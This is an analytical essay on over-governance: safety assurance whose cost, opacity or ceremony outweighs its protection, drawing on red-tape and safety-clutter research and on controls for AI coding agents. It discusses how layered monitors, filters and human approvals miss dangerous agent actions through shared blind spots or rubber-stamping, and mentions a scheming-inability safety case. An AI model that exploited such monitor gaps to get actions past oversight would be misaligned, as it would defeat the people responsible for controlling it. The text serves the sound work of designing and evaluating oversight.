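# Over-governance: when safety assurance becomes too costly, opaque or ceremonial for the work it protects

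## What assurance is for and when there is too much of it

Over-governance is safety assurance whose burden on the work it protects outweighs the protection it provides. Scholars of public administration have studied this problem as "red tape" for more than thirty years, and some safety scientists make a similar complaint about their own profession. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the concern more pressing, because governments and companies are adding tests, audits and approval steps just as AI systems begin to act on their own, faster than people can follow.

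Assurance means checking whether a system is safe enough and giving others evidence that it is. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word to accountancy and divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results against a benchmark or a legal requirement, and communicating the findings to people who will rely on them. Techniques range from open-ended risk assessments, through audits for bias and compliance, to formal verification, which often uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets stated requirements. The aim is to base trust on evidence, so that a buyer who cannot test a model can rely on someone else's test. Problems can start when an organisation produces the evidence without doing much of the checking.

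Governance is a wider term than assurance, covering the laws, policies, institutions and norms through which people make decisions about AI. A post on the website of ISACA, an association of IT auditors, sponsored by a company called QA, illustrates the difference with aviation. Governance there consists of the regulators' rules, the treaties and the airlines' policies, while assurance consists of the inspections, tests and maintenance checks that show an aircraft is airworthy.

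A control is a specific safeguard, such as a test, an approval step, an audit or an automatic filter. ERA's *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition in the risk-management standard ISO 31000, in which a control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. According to a note to the definition, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", so a measure can count as a control under the standard even if it does nothing.

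A governance layer is a set of controls that one body or mechanism runs, alongside other layers covering the same work. For example, the security team's permission rules might be followed by a legal review and then an outside audit. Layers can do different jobs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) separates oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organisation answer for the action and repair the damage. A layer that never stops anything may therefore still be worth keeping for the record it leaves.

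### A firm with a coding agent

Suppose a small software firm has an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself, and the agent takes 100,000 actions a year, or 400 on each of 250 working days. Most are routine, such as opening a file, searching the code or running a test. Some change things, such as editing a configuration or installing a package from a public repository. A few, such as deleting the customer database, could hurt the firm badly. The firm must decide whether an engineer, a fixed rule, a second AI model or nobody has to approve an action before it runs, and it can choose differently for different actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that a read-only step may need no interruption.

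A miss is a dangerous case that a control fails to catch, such as the deletion command if the approver lets it through. A false stop is a harmless case that a control blocks or delays, such as a test run that waits forty minutes because the engineer is at lunch. A control's detection rate is the share of dangerous cases it catches.

A control's recurring cost is what it requires every period or every use, rather than once at set-up. Writing the permission rules might take an employee a week at set-up, but the approvals continue for as long as the agent runs. At this volume, even five extra seconds per action add up to about 140 hours a year.

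Mission viability is an organisation's or project's ability to do what it exists to do with the money, time and staff attention it has. This firm's mission is to ship software, and attention is probably its tightest limit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what the user of an agent must do at once: pursue their own goal, grant permissions, check the agent's choices for accuracy, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its possible consequences. The engineer who approves actions is usually the one who should be building the product. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that effective oversight, even where it is possible, can be burdensome enough to undermine the reason for using an agent, which is that it works without supervision.

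### A claim about burden and protection

Over-governance has no standard definition, but several related terms are in use. Nieto Rodriguez (2026), in *The Governance Gap*, writes of a "governance trap" and of "governance debt", a term modelled on the technical debt that programmers accumulate by taking shortcuts. In this account, each new layer of governance solves a local problem but makes the whole more complex. The evidence is twenty years of personal observation in banks, drug companies, government agencies and elsewhere, without measurements. Another term, "governance theater", has two meanings. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* (2026) uses it for the appearance of oversight without the substance. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) uses it for policies about capabilities that a system does not have, which would cover a rule on the coding agent's e-mails if the agent had no way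 to send any.

Research on red tape has tried the longest to define the idea. Pérez (2022), in *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration*, starts from political scientist Barry Bozeman's 1993 definition of red tape as rules that remain in force and impose a compliance burden but do nothing for their intended purpose. This definition is very narrow, because it excludes a rule that does a little good but imposes a ruinous burden. A definition from 2000 instead counts managers' impressions that burdensome rules harm the organisation, which makes red tape a matter of opinion. A 2005 definition covers burdensome rules that have negative effects on performance.

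For safety work, the useful definition of over-governance is assurance that adds more burden to the mission than protection. This test applies to each control given the others already in place, so a fifth approval step adds protection only against what the first four would miss. A control that works can still fail the test. If an automatic filter would stop the same dangerous commands as an engineer at a tenth of the cost, keeping the engineer adds burden but no protection.

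Whether assurance is excessive does not depend on how many rules there are. Bozeman distinguished red tape from formalisation, the extent of written rules and procedures, and safety-critical industries show why the distinction matters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside critique of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to work covertly against its developers. One of the reviewers' objections was that aviation, car making, nuclear power and medical devices never accept product testing alone. Those industries also want evidence about the process and the organisation behind the product, which means more layers of assurance. The reviewers wanted the same for AI systems capable of severe harm.

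However, even a single rule can be far too much. Whether "an engineer approves every action" is excessive depends on what the actions can do. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with a simple model that weighs the cost of reviewing an action against the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. When the harm is about a third of the review cost, the lowest-cost policy is to review roughly a fifth of the actions. When the harm exceeds the review cost, the lowest-cost policy is to review them all. They acknowledge that the parameters are invented, but exact figures aren't needed to show that the same rule can be too lax or excessive, depending on the deployment. The UK government guidance similarly allows a smaller range of assurance techniques for low-risk uses of AI.

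### Three forms

The Stanford post criticises an unnamed consultancy's white paper for recommending at least seven committees or other oversight structures for a company's AI projects. If several of them must approve a project and each meets monthly or quarterly, even a modest deployment takes months. With seven bodies reviewing a decision, nobody clearly owns it, and each body's members may assume that the others looked closely. The company then produces a lot of paperwork to demonstrate diligence but exercises little judgement. The post has no data on actual companies, but its complaints correspond fairly well to three forms of over-governance, each of which can occur without the other two.

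Assurance can be too costly. Suppose the coding firm has its best engineer read all 400 daily actions against a one-page policy. She catches nearly every dangerous one and everybody understands the process, but she has no time left to write software. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), an interview study, reports that communication between operating departments and governance units in public bodies was prohibitively costly even before AI agents multiplied the events they had to discuss.

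Assurance can also be too opaque. The firm might instead buy a cheap automatic filter that does block dangerous commands, but that nobody on the staff can explain, adjust or overrule. When the filter blocks a legitimate release, no one knows whom to ask, and when a new danger turns up, no one can tell whether the filter covers it. In larger organisations, the opacity often comes from how authority is divided. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, describes an AI lending system in which technology teams run the infrastructure, compliance staff interpret the regulations, lawyers manage liability, another unit oversees the data and operational managers act on the results. Frimpong hypothesises, but does not test, that regulatory pressure multiplies such arrangements and so weakens real control over the system. Safety clutter, meaning procedures, documents and roles that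 do not contribute to operational safety, can have a similar effect in any industry.

Finally, a control is ceremonial when people carry it out and record it but it can do little to detect or stop a failure. At the coding firm, an engineer might click "approve all" each morning. The step takes two seconds, everyone understands it, and the log shows 100,000 approvals, but the deletion command would be approved with the rest. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives two reasons why such a ritual may be harmful. The mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control, and blame for a failure can shift from the designers to the individual overseer, who becomes a scapegoat. A firm under that illusion may also give its agent powers it would otherwise have withheld, in which case the daily click leaves the firm less safe than having no check at all.

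### Two opposite errors

An organisation can misjudge whether a control is worth keeping, and so keep a useless one or drop a useful one. These two mistakes are discovered in different ways.

Engineers notice the delay from a pointless approval the same day and can complain to a manager, but nobody sees the accidents that a useful control prevents. Suppose an approval step at the coding firm prevents, on average, one lost database every five years, and the firm abolishes it. The firm has about a four in five chance of getting through the first year without a loss. If many firms made the same mistake, more than half would still have a clean record after three years. Meanwhile, the saved hours would show up in the accounts, and the people who had argued for the change would look right. Until a database is lost, a firm cannot tell from its own experience whether the step it dropped was useful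 or worthless.

A useless control also does harm that is hard to see. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that a code reviewer who re-checks a reliable module has less capacity left for a fragile one, so an unnecessary check can let a failure through somewhere else, and nobody will trace the failure back to the check. Products that a firm never started because approval looked hopeless leave no trace either. A clean safety record can mislead too, since defenders of an empty ritual can cite it as proof that the ritual works, and a firm that abolished a good control can cite it as proof that the control was unnecessary.

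Assurance can also be excessive and inadequate at the same time. *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural testing of AI can establish, argues that governance regimes assume verification methods that only partly exist, and that weaker methods are used in their place and treated as more conclusive than they are. On that view, a company can do a great deal of assurance work and still be badly protected. The coding firm would be in that position if it reviewed every file the agent opened but never asked whether the agent needed permission to delete databases.

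### Who raises the charge

Companies that bear the cost of controls, or whose sales depend on a customer's approval, have an obvious reason to complain about too much assurance. *An Open Letter to AI Governance Committees* (Delgado, Sobylak and Troyer, 2025) warns against "paralyzing progress". It comes from staff of Lighthouse, which helps clients find electronic evidence for legal disputes and has an interest in getting committees' approval. Operational staff complain as well. Most of the people interviewed for the public-sector study supported moving governance duties to the departments that use the agents, although the study concludes that some central oversight must probably remain.

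Safety scientists also criticize assurance, and their criticism is harder to dismiss as a wish to cut compliance costs. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish activities whose main purpose is to manage safety from the prevention of injury. They argue that these activities are primarily a performance, which may or may not also prevent injuries. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks.

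There are good reasons to distrust complaints about red tape as evidence of over-governance. A blog post from the LSE (2024) argues that rules reflect the outcome of political disputes, and that the losers experience them as red tape. Even the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that wants less red tape, concedes that people disagree about which regulations are justified and which are red tape. Most measures of red tape come from surveys of managers' perceptions, and Pérez describes an experiment in which the wording of the questions changed the answers. The researcher who ran it recommended leaving the words "red tape" out of questionnaires.

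But people who argue for more assurance can have an interest too. QA paid to publish a case for more AI assurance and presumably hopes to sell such services. The UK government promotes assurance partly as an industry, modelled on the country's cyber security sector, which is worth nearly £4 billion. Ignoring everyone with a motive would leave few people on either side. A control's burden and the protection it gives don't depend on who complains about them, and people on both sides tend to see only some of its effects. An engineer at the coding firm who says that approvals waste half her day may be right about how long they take but wrong that the time is wasted. To find out, the firm would have to time the approvals and test whether they catch anything.

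## How controls accumulate and become hard to understand

Organisations rarely run such a test before they add a control, and they rarely remove a control once they have it. In a 2018 paper, the safety scientists Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker named the result "safety clutter". They traced it to duplicated activities, rules applied too widely and overly detailed procedures, and argued that it persists because adding safety work is much easier than removing it.

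In the Safety Labs by Slice interview *How To Reduce Safety Clutter*, Rae explains that the paper grew out of studies on other subjects, for which the researchers had spent weeks or months at a time in workplaces, sitting in meetings and talking to staff. They pooled their observations, looked for patterns and took their tentative conclusions to safety practitioners to see which ones the practitioners would dispute. This method can show how clutter arises, but not how common it is or how many injuries it causes. Rae says the evidence is weakest on harm.

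### Duplication, generalisation and over-specification

Duplication means doing several activities that serve the same function. In the paper's worst case, a subcontractor's worker had to sit through five safety inductions before starting work: a general one and a project one from the client, the same two from the contractor, and another for the site. The inductions multiplied without anyone being careless, because auditors expected both the client and the contractor to prove that everyone had had one. Whoever ran the project found the general induction too vague and added a specific one, but could not drop the general one because of the audits.

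Generalisation means applying a rule outside the setting where it makes sense. Rae tells of a manager who had to confirm that a site complied with the company's rule on working at height. Nobody there was working at height, so he asked someone to put up a ladder. Exceptions can add paperwork too. If everyone on a hazardous site must take a course, exempting the office cleaners may require a risk assessment showing that they never enter the dangerous area. Provan, in Workplace Health and Safety Queensland's *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (2020), describes companies that extended permits from high-risk jobs to every job. Workers then filled in five or ten times as many permits, became quick at it, and stopped treating the high-risk fifth of jobs differently.

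Over-specification means adding detail until a procedure no longer fits the work. No procedure can list every step, so each mishap reveals a missing one, which the writers then add. Someone with a slightly different job must then break the rules or do pointless things. Provan said on The Safety of Work, a podcast he presents with Rae, that he had found a 28-page instruction for spraying weeds on a concrete path with a biodegradable product sold in supermarkets.

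This could easily happen at the software firm with the coding agent. Suppose the agent installs a malicious package. The firm might respond with three measures, each a reasonable answer to somebody's worry. It might require approval for every file change as well as every installation, have the security and legal teams each keep their own approval log, and add twelve questions to the approver's checklist.

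### Why adding is easier than removing

Rae became interested in clutter when he heard a company's general manager for safety complain about "Take 5" cards, on which workers note hazards before starting a job. The manager could have introduced the cards on a whim, with no evidence that they would work, but to abolish them he needed the board's approval and evidence that they did not work.

Organizations have far more occasions to add controls than to remove them. Accident investigators recommend new measures, auditors ask for missing documents, and each manager who reviews a report wants to contribute something. Rae can think of only one well-known accident report that blamed an accumulation of rules, the inquiry into the Clapham Junction rail crash.

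Fear of blame also keeps old controls in place. A regulator interviewed for *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) said that companies may keep old policies in case they change one and an accident follows. This caution makes sense for the individual manager. An engineer who keeps a useless approval step wastes her firm's time, but nobody will hold her responsible for that. If she removes the step and the firm then loses a database, everyone will know whose decision it was.

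Many of the people Lim and colleagues interviewed attributed the paperwork to lawyers and regulators. Rae doubts this. Regulators have told him that they do not want forms which companies believe they require, and he thinks "legal reasons" is often a more acceptable way of saying that people fear criticism. He also argues that paperwork is a poor legal defence, especially if a court sees that the company produced it only to protect itself. But a company's mistaken belief that a regulator wants a form is enough to keep that form in use.

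There is a case for requiring a stronger justification to remove a control than to add one. Whoever wants to remove a control may not know why it is there, and a firm should hesitate if the possible loss is severe. But that argument doesn't justify adding controls without evidence, and it depends on good evidence eventually settling whether a control should stay. Rae once assumed that it would. His group has since run controlled trials of some safety activities and concluded that they were detrimental and didn't work as people thought. The companies that had gone to considerable effort to support the trials still use those activities.

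### What later studies of construction found

Lim and colleagues at RMIT University interviewed 18 people from Australian construction, nine of them from contractors and the rest from clients, regulators, unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. They identified nine attributes of clutter and ten causes. One cause, "accumulation without review", closely matches the 2018 account. A consultant described how a short document grows to 20, 30 or 50 pages because people add to it after every incident and never take anything out. Large contractors, which have an interest in less paperwork, partly funded the study, but union representatives made many of the same complaints.

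In the United States, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, held three seven-hour focus groups with 29 construction safety experts, and one researcher spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. They concluded that most kinds of clutter are "conditional", meaning that a useful activity becomes wasteful because it is excessive, irrelevant to the job or hard for workers to use. Only "pure" clutter has little value however well people carry it out. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's summary, *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), gives the example of using the rate of all recordable injuries to judge the risk of serious ones. A firm that deletes conditional clutter may lose a protection that it could have repaired.

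These studies give fairly convincing evidence that controls accumulate in the way Rae and his co-authors described, but much weaker evidence on whether the controls were useless. Both teams asked people which activities seemed wasteful and why, and neither removed an activity to see what happened. Provan told his Queensland audience that clutter makes organisations less safe, but Raheemy and colleagues write that a direct causal link to serious injuries still needs more evidence. Lim and colleagues say that the consequences of removing supposed clutter remain untested.

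### Overlooking what could be taken away

A simpler obstacle is that people often do not think of removing anything. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments. In one, participants had to strengthen a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner. They could add supports, or remove the block so that the roof sat on the wide base below. The researchers told 98 participants that each added piece would cost 10 cents, and 40 of them removed the block. They told another 99 both this and that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them removed it, according to Science News Explores' *Most people will add something — even when subtracting makes more sense*. The reminder gave people no new way to solve the problem, so its effect suggests that many in the first group had not considered removal.

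Participants in other experiments also missed good subtractions more often when they had only one chance to notice that adding worked badly, or when something else took up part of their attention. If the same holds in offices, paperwork may build up partly because the people with the most of it have the least attention to spare for noticing what could be removed. In *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary on the experiments, Meyvis and Yoon mention a real case in which a new university president asked for suggestions for improvement and only 11% of them involved removing something.

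Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one success, in which participants produced 1,155 ideas for adding and 297 for subtracting. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, tested 58 adults and 58 children. Adults showed no preference for adding in the plain version of a puzzle about making a grid symmetrical. In the Lego task, a bias appeared only when the researchers counted people who both added and removed bricks together with those who only added, and Swedes were more likely than Americans to subtract. The samples are too small to refute the original finding, but the results are a reason not to assume the bias is universal.

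The bias cannot explain the Take 5 cards, because the general manager had already thought of getting rid of them. He also risked a great deal of blame for doing so, which nobody in the Lego experiment did for taking away a block. An organisation may therefore need both to remind people that controls can be removed and to protect whoever proposes removing one.

### Controls that make sense one at a time

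Suppose ten managers at the coding firm each add an approval step that delays a release by one working day. Each reasonably decides that guarding against the danger that worries them is worth a day's delay. Releases now take two weeks longer, including those that fix security holes. Each manager may have been right about their own step, but nobody decided that the ten steps together were worth a two-week delay.

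van de Poll (2026), in *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings*, tries to put this kind of argument into mathematics. Each mechanism in an organisation, such as an approval step, has a positive or negative effect on each of the organisation's objectives. Its magnitude M is the sum of those effects ignoring their signs, and its net direction D is the sum with the signs included. Internal conflict is then C = 1 − |D|/M. If an approval step scores +5 for security, −3 for speed and −1 for staff retention, then M is 9, D is 1 and C is 8/9, so most of what the step does cancels out. The model takes the step's realised performance to be effort × M × (1 − C).

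That expression simplifies to effort × |D|, which ignores the sign of D. A step that scores +3 for security and −5 for speed would therefore count as a contribution of 2, even though it does net harm. The model also totals the mechanisms separately, so a second, identical approval step counts in full even if it catches nothing new. The model is theoretical and includes no measurements. The algebra is weaker than the verbal argument that people justify a control by its effect on one objective, while its side effects on the others accumulate without anyone adding them up.

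### When redundancy protects

Safety engineers often layer controls deliberately because any one of them can fail, a principle called defence in depth. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a position paper, calls this philosophy diametrically opposed to a "new view" of safety that includes Dekker's work. It cites a description of the new view's approach as working as close as possible to the boundaries of failure. Readers who share the paper's worry about this approach will not want critics of clutter to decide which controls to remove.

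Redundant checks can greatly reduce the number of dangerous actions that are missed. Suppose the coding firm sends every action through an automatic filter, a second AI model and an engineer, and each misses 20% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, meaning that an action missed by one layer is no more likely to be missed by the others, then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of dangerous actions get past all three. This is a serious objection to Rae's remark, quoted in The Safety of Work's *What is safety clutter?*, that when two activities perform the same function, at least one is unnecessary. Two engineers who check the same command perform the same function, but if each misses 20% of dangerous commands and their misses are independent, adding the second reduces the share missed to 4%.

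This works only if the layers fail independently. If all three share a blind spot, the same 20% of dangerous actions gets past each of them, and the second and third layers add nothing. They could easily share one if, for example, the filter, the model and the engineer all judge an installation by the package's name. None of them would then notice malicious code in a package with a respectable name.

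False stops accumulate too. If each of the three layers independently blocks 5% of harmless actions, about 86% get through all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and the firm blocks or delays the other 14% or so. The table applies these figures to the agent's 400 actions a day and assumes that 10 of its 100,000 actions a year are dangerous. In the third row, half of each layer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, and the rest are independent.

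| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed | Misses | Harmless actions stopped | False stops per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 20% | 2 a year | 5% | 20 |
| Three layers, independent misses | 0.8% | 1 in about 12 years | 14% | 57 |
| Three layers, half the misses shared | 10% | 1 a year | 14% | 57 |
| Three layers, all misses shared | 20% | 2 a year | 14% | 57 |

In the half-shared case, the third layer reduces misses only from about 11% to 10% and adds about 18 false stops a day. A different kind of check aimed at the blind spot, such as scanning the contents of packages, would probably do far more good. Redundancy therefore justifies a control only if there is reason to think it fails on different cases from the others, so it doesn't justify five inductions with the same slides.

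Layers of control in automated systems can depend on one another in less obvious ways. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes a fraud detector that works from out-of-date customer records. A transaction that should get a risk score of 0.85 gets 0.62, too low to trigger a review. The decision log accurately records the wrong data. A completeness check finds every field filled in, and a monitor for unusual patterns may detect none. Since nobody reviewed the transaction, there is no case file to check the record against. Solozobov calls such layers a serial dependency chain rather than independent defences, because each inherits the errors of the one before.

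### How accumulation makes assurance opaque

Secrecy can make assurance opaque, as when a developer redacts a safety report, but an organisation can lose track of its own controls even when everyone can read every document.

One reason controls become hard to understand is the volume of documentation. An employers' representative told Lim and colleagues that companies had introduced short hazard cards because nobody read the 60 to 90 pages of the existing work statements. The companies kept both, although they covered the same risks. Long documents also come to contradict each other. One contractor repeated its requirements for working at height in so many places that a single change in the law required about 20 updates. Staff might miss one or two, and crews would then follow conflicting instructions.

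When nobody reads the records, a real warning can be missed. At a mine that Provan visited, managers told him that their pre-start cards were working because people were filling them in. He and the staff went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that identified a hazard. Both came from one worker, who had reported the same broken machine on consecutive days. Nobody had noticed his reports. On the third day the machine was still broken, but he did the job because it had to be done.

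Divided responsibility also makes controls accumulate and become harder to understand. One contractor told Lim and colleagues about nine audits in 20 days. Another dealt with four or five external auditors a year, each with a different idea of what a safety system should contain, and kept rewriting the system to suit them. The resulting document is a compromise between outsiders, and there may be no single person who can tell an employee why it includes a certain step. Inquiries into major accidents have called for independent safety departments, but Rae argues that staff who don't choose the equipment, hire the workers or design the jobs can influence safety mainly through paperwork.

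AI systems can split responsibility in a similar way. In Solozobov's example, a model gives each payment a risk score, and a fixed rule sends payments scoring 0.75 or more to a human reviewer. A payment that scores 0.72 goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. The data scientists own the model, the business or compliance staff own the threshold, and neither group may fully understand how the two interact. The model and the rule may also keep logs in different formats and delete them on different dates. Each team can then show that its own part worked as designed, but nobody can say whether the payment should have gone through.

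### Records that outlive the reasons

Solozobov's name for the general problem is "structural accountability collapse". It occurs when automated decisions become so fast, numerous and opaque that an organisation can no longer collect the evidence needed to explain them, although it still produces its compliance documents. Compliance evidence demonstrates that people followed a process. What Solozobov calls governance evidence lets someone work out afterwards whether the process was adequate to the risk, and it must meet three conditions:

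- **Reconstructability:** an investigator can rebuild how the decision came about from the records.
- **Evaluability:** the records contain enough context to judge whether the way of deciding was appropriate.
- **Contemporaneity:** the evidence dates from the time of the decision.

Suppose the coding agent deletes the customer database after an engineer approves the command. A log entry with her name, the time and the word "approved" is adequate compliance evidence. To reconstruct the decision, the firm would also need the agent's instructions and whatever the engineer saw on her screen. To evaluate it, the firm would need to know what risks she was supposed to check for and whether she had the information to do so. An explanation she wrote the following week would not be contemporaneous, and neither would the risk assessments that, according to Rae, people write after they have made up their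 minds. Even a complete record has limits because, as Solozobov concedes, the log alone cannot show whether a human decision was considered or ceremonial.

Solozobov also compares four kinds of system by which of six types of evidence they produce without extra equipment. These types include the context of a decision, its logic and any human override. Systems of fixed rules produce five, systems that combine a model with rules produce three, models with a human reviewer produce one, and teams of AI agents that delegate tasks to each other produce none. Logs from these teams typically record what the agents did but not why anyone authorised it. The coding firm's single agent might do better, since Solozobov excludes simpler, tightly constrained agents from the category of delegating teams.

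Solozobov describes the paper as theory-building and says that the chain of inherited errors remains untested. The ratings are one researcher's judgements about types of system, not measurements of actual systems, and they build on four earlier studies by the same researcher. It is plausible that compliant organisations often cannot reconstruct their decisions, but the paper does not count how often this happens.

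A companion study, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), tested ways of noticing that a credit-scoring model has deteriorated before anyone knows which borrowers defaulted, and compared the results with earlier ones from fraud detection. When only the relationship between borrowers' characteristics and their defaults changed, none of the warning signals moved. This is nearly true by definition, since the signals do not use the outcomes, but it clearly shows a blind spot that more monitoring of the same kind would not remove. The study did not test whether staff can reconstruct a decision.

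Measuring that would require new tools. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability for applications built on language models, reports that no instrument yet exists for testing whether a decision can be reconstructed from end to end. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes a simple exercise that organisations could use in the meantime. An examiner picks one recent case that AI influenced and asks for a limited set of records within a fixed time, and an independent reviewer tries to follow the case from beginning to end. Any gap counts as a weakness to repair and retest. Regular drills, on cases the organisation had not chosen itself, would show how often its records fail to explain its decisions.

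## What recurring assurance costs in money, computing and attention

Every control that an organisation keeps running, including drills, takes staff time. The costs of a control can be divided into four kinds, which grow with different things. A firm pays the set-up cost once, however much it uses the control. Upkeep continues every year, even if the control has nothing to check. Usage costs rise with the number of cases. The fourth kind is attention, the time people spend on the control, which often appears in no budget because those people are already on the payroll or don't work for the firm.

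Some of the most detailed cost estimates for AI come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. It estimates what the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would cost companies that develop "high-risk" AI, such as a system that decides who gets into a university. These companies would need a quality management system, which is a set of procedures, responsibilities and records for keeping products up to standard. A 100-person firm without one would pay an estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and get a first product certified.

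Maintaining the system would cost another €71,400 a year, €62,400 for one full-time employee and €9,000 for an outside audit. After three to five years, the firm would have spent more on upkeep than on set-up. Meeting the requirements for the AI product would take a further 343 hours of staff time a year, or about nine working weeks.

These figures are uncertain. The quality-system estimates come mainly from one health-software specialist at Philips, who described a firm launching a medical device. Of the 11 people who answered a survey at the researchers' workshop, six judged his numbers the most realistic. The law's cost also includes only spending that a firm would not otherwise have made, and it is unclear how much of the upkeep that is. Renda and colleagues write that for a firm that already has a quality system, the upkeep cost is indistinguishable from normal good practice, but their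 table lists the same €71,400 for such a firm.

### Why small firms pay more per employee

A small firm needs many of the same procedures as a large one but has fewer employees and sales to spread the cost over. Renda and colleagues assume that about half of the set-up work is the same for every firm and the rest grows with the number of staff. Every firm also pays for the yearly audit and the full-time employee. Their formula for the first year's cost is fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100), where the fixed cost is about €167,000 to €236,000 and the variable cost is about €97,000 to €166,000.

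| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The firm of ten pays more than six times as much per employee as the firm of 100. Much of the gap comes from assuming that even a tiny firm must employ someone full-time to look after its quality system. If the firm of ten needed only a tenth of a full-time post, it would save about €56,000 but still pay more than four times as much per employee. Representatives of small firms suggested sharing systems for testing and legal advice, which would let firms split some of their fixed costs.

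### What an outside audit costs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. At higher levels, auditors get more access and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | What the auditors do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system for weeks or a few months, and take much of what the company says on trust | $300,000–600,000 |
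| 2, moderate | Spend months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's own tests | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Monitor the whole company for several years with full access to its models | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Verify continuously, with methods meant to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues offer these numbers "with very high uncertainty" and do not show how they arrived at them. Auditors had already run early pilots at level 1, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. The highest prices are therefore guesses about services that did not yet exist. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they probably know what this work costs, but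 they also have an interest in more of it being done.

The first two prices each cover a single engagement. Developers keep changing their models, filters and other software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer that bought a level 1 audit for each of four releases a year would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million, not far from the price of continuous monitoring. Higher levels also take up more of the company's staff time, which the estimates don't show separately. Automation could make audits cheaper, but auditors may need to spend more on computing as the possible harm grows, which could cancel the saving.

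### What automatic checks add to the computing bill

An automated check can add very little time per use. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, built a system that makes AI coding agents follow a fixed process. Validators check each task, and the agent cannot carry it out without a single-use token, which the system issues only after validation. The system also logs every step and saves its state so that work can resume after an interruption. Together, these steps added 33.3 milliseconds per task, or 1.1% of a typical three-second call to an AI model. If the coding firm put each of its agent's 100,000 yearly actions through the same process, it would add less than an hour a year.

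However, that measurement leaves out the validators' own model calls, which are likely to be the largest source of added time and computing. The researchers replaced every model call with a dummy to isolate the overhead of the machinery. If three validators each used a language model to read a task and took three seconds, one after another, they would add nine seconds per task, or 270 times the measured overhead. Running them side by side would cut the delay to about three seconds but would not reduce the computing bill.

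Rejected work also has to be redone. When Prifti and colleagues tried the process on real software bugs, 40% to 90% of tasks, depending on the run, needed at least one more round. The extra rounds helped the agents fix more bugs, but a budget that allowed for only 1.1% overhead would have been far too small.

Percentages like this also depend on how long the task takes. The same 33.3 milliseconds would be about 7% of a half-second model call, but could easily be longer than the time needed to open a file.

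*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) lists delays that a benchmark on a test system can miss. Oswal and Cadeddu give no measurements, and they work for Aurite AI, which is developing a product that approves or refuses agents' actions. In their design, an agent must wait while its request crosses the network, the system applies the policy and a database stores the decision. If the system also signs each record in sequence before replying, requests queue behind one another, and the slowest take far longer than the typical one, a difference that an average would not show.

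They are also expensive to set up. An agent under this kind of control needs several times as much code as one without, although firms can reuse most of that code, so the tenth agent costs a small fraction of the first. Each agent also needs a small companion program to manage its credentials, which Oswal and Cadeddu call the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. The system refuses every request it cannot check, so an outage in the control stops all the agents that depend on it.

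Even an automatic control needs people to look after it. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their own components, meant to verify records, verified nothing for fifty days while its status showed it as ready. Someone has to test for such failures, and that time should count as part of the yearly upkeep.

### Putting a price on attention

Automatic checks make work for people whenever they stop something harmless, and a firm that looks only at its computing bill will miss nearly all of that work. In the earlier example, one layer of control wrongly stopped 20 of the coding agent's actions a day. If an engineer needs two minutes to clear each one, the firm loses about 167 hours a year, compared with less than an hour for the process that Prifti and colleagues measured.

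Good measurements of the attention that AI controls take are scarce, but the European Commission has tried to price a much more familiar control. EU privacy rules require most websites to ask visitors before storing cookies, small files that can track them, and so people spend a lot of time clicking on banners. In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied proposals to simplify EU digital law, officials estimated the cost in four steps:

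1. The average user visits 100 websites a month, and 85 of them show a banner.
2. At 3.5 seconds per banner, that makes 85 × 3.5 × 12 = 3,570 seconds a year, or just under an hour.
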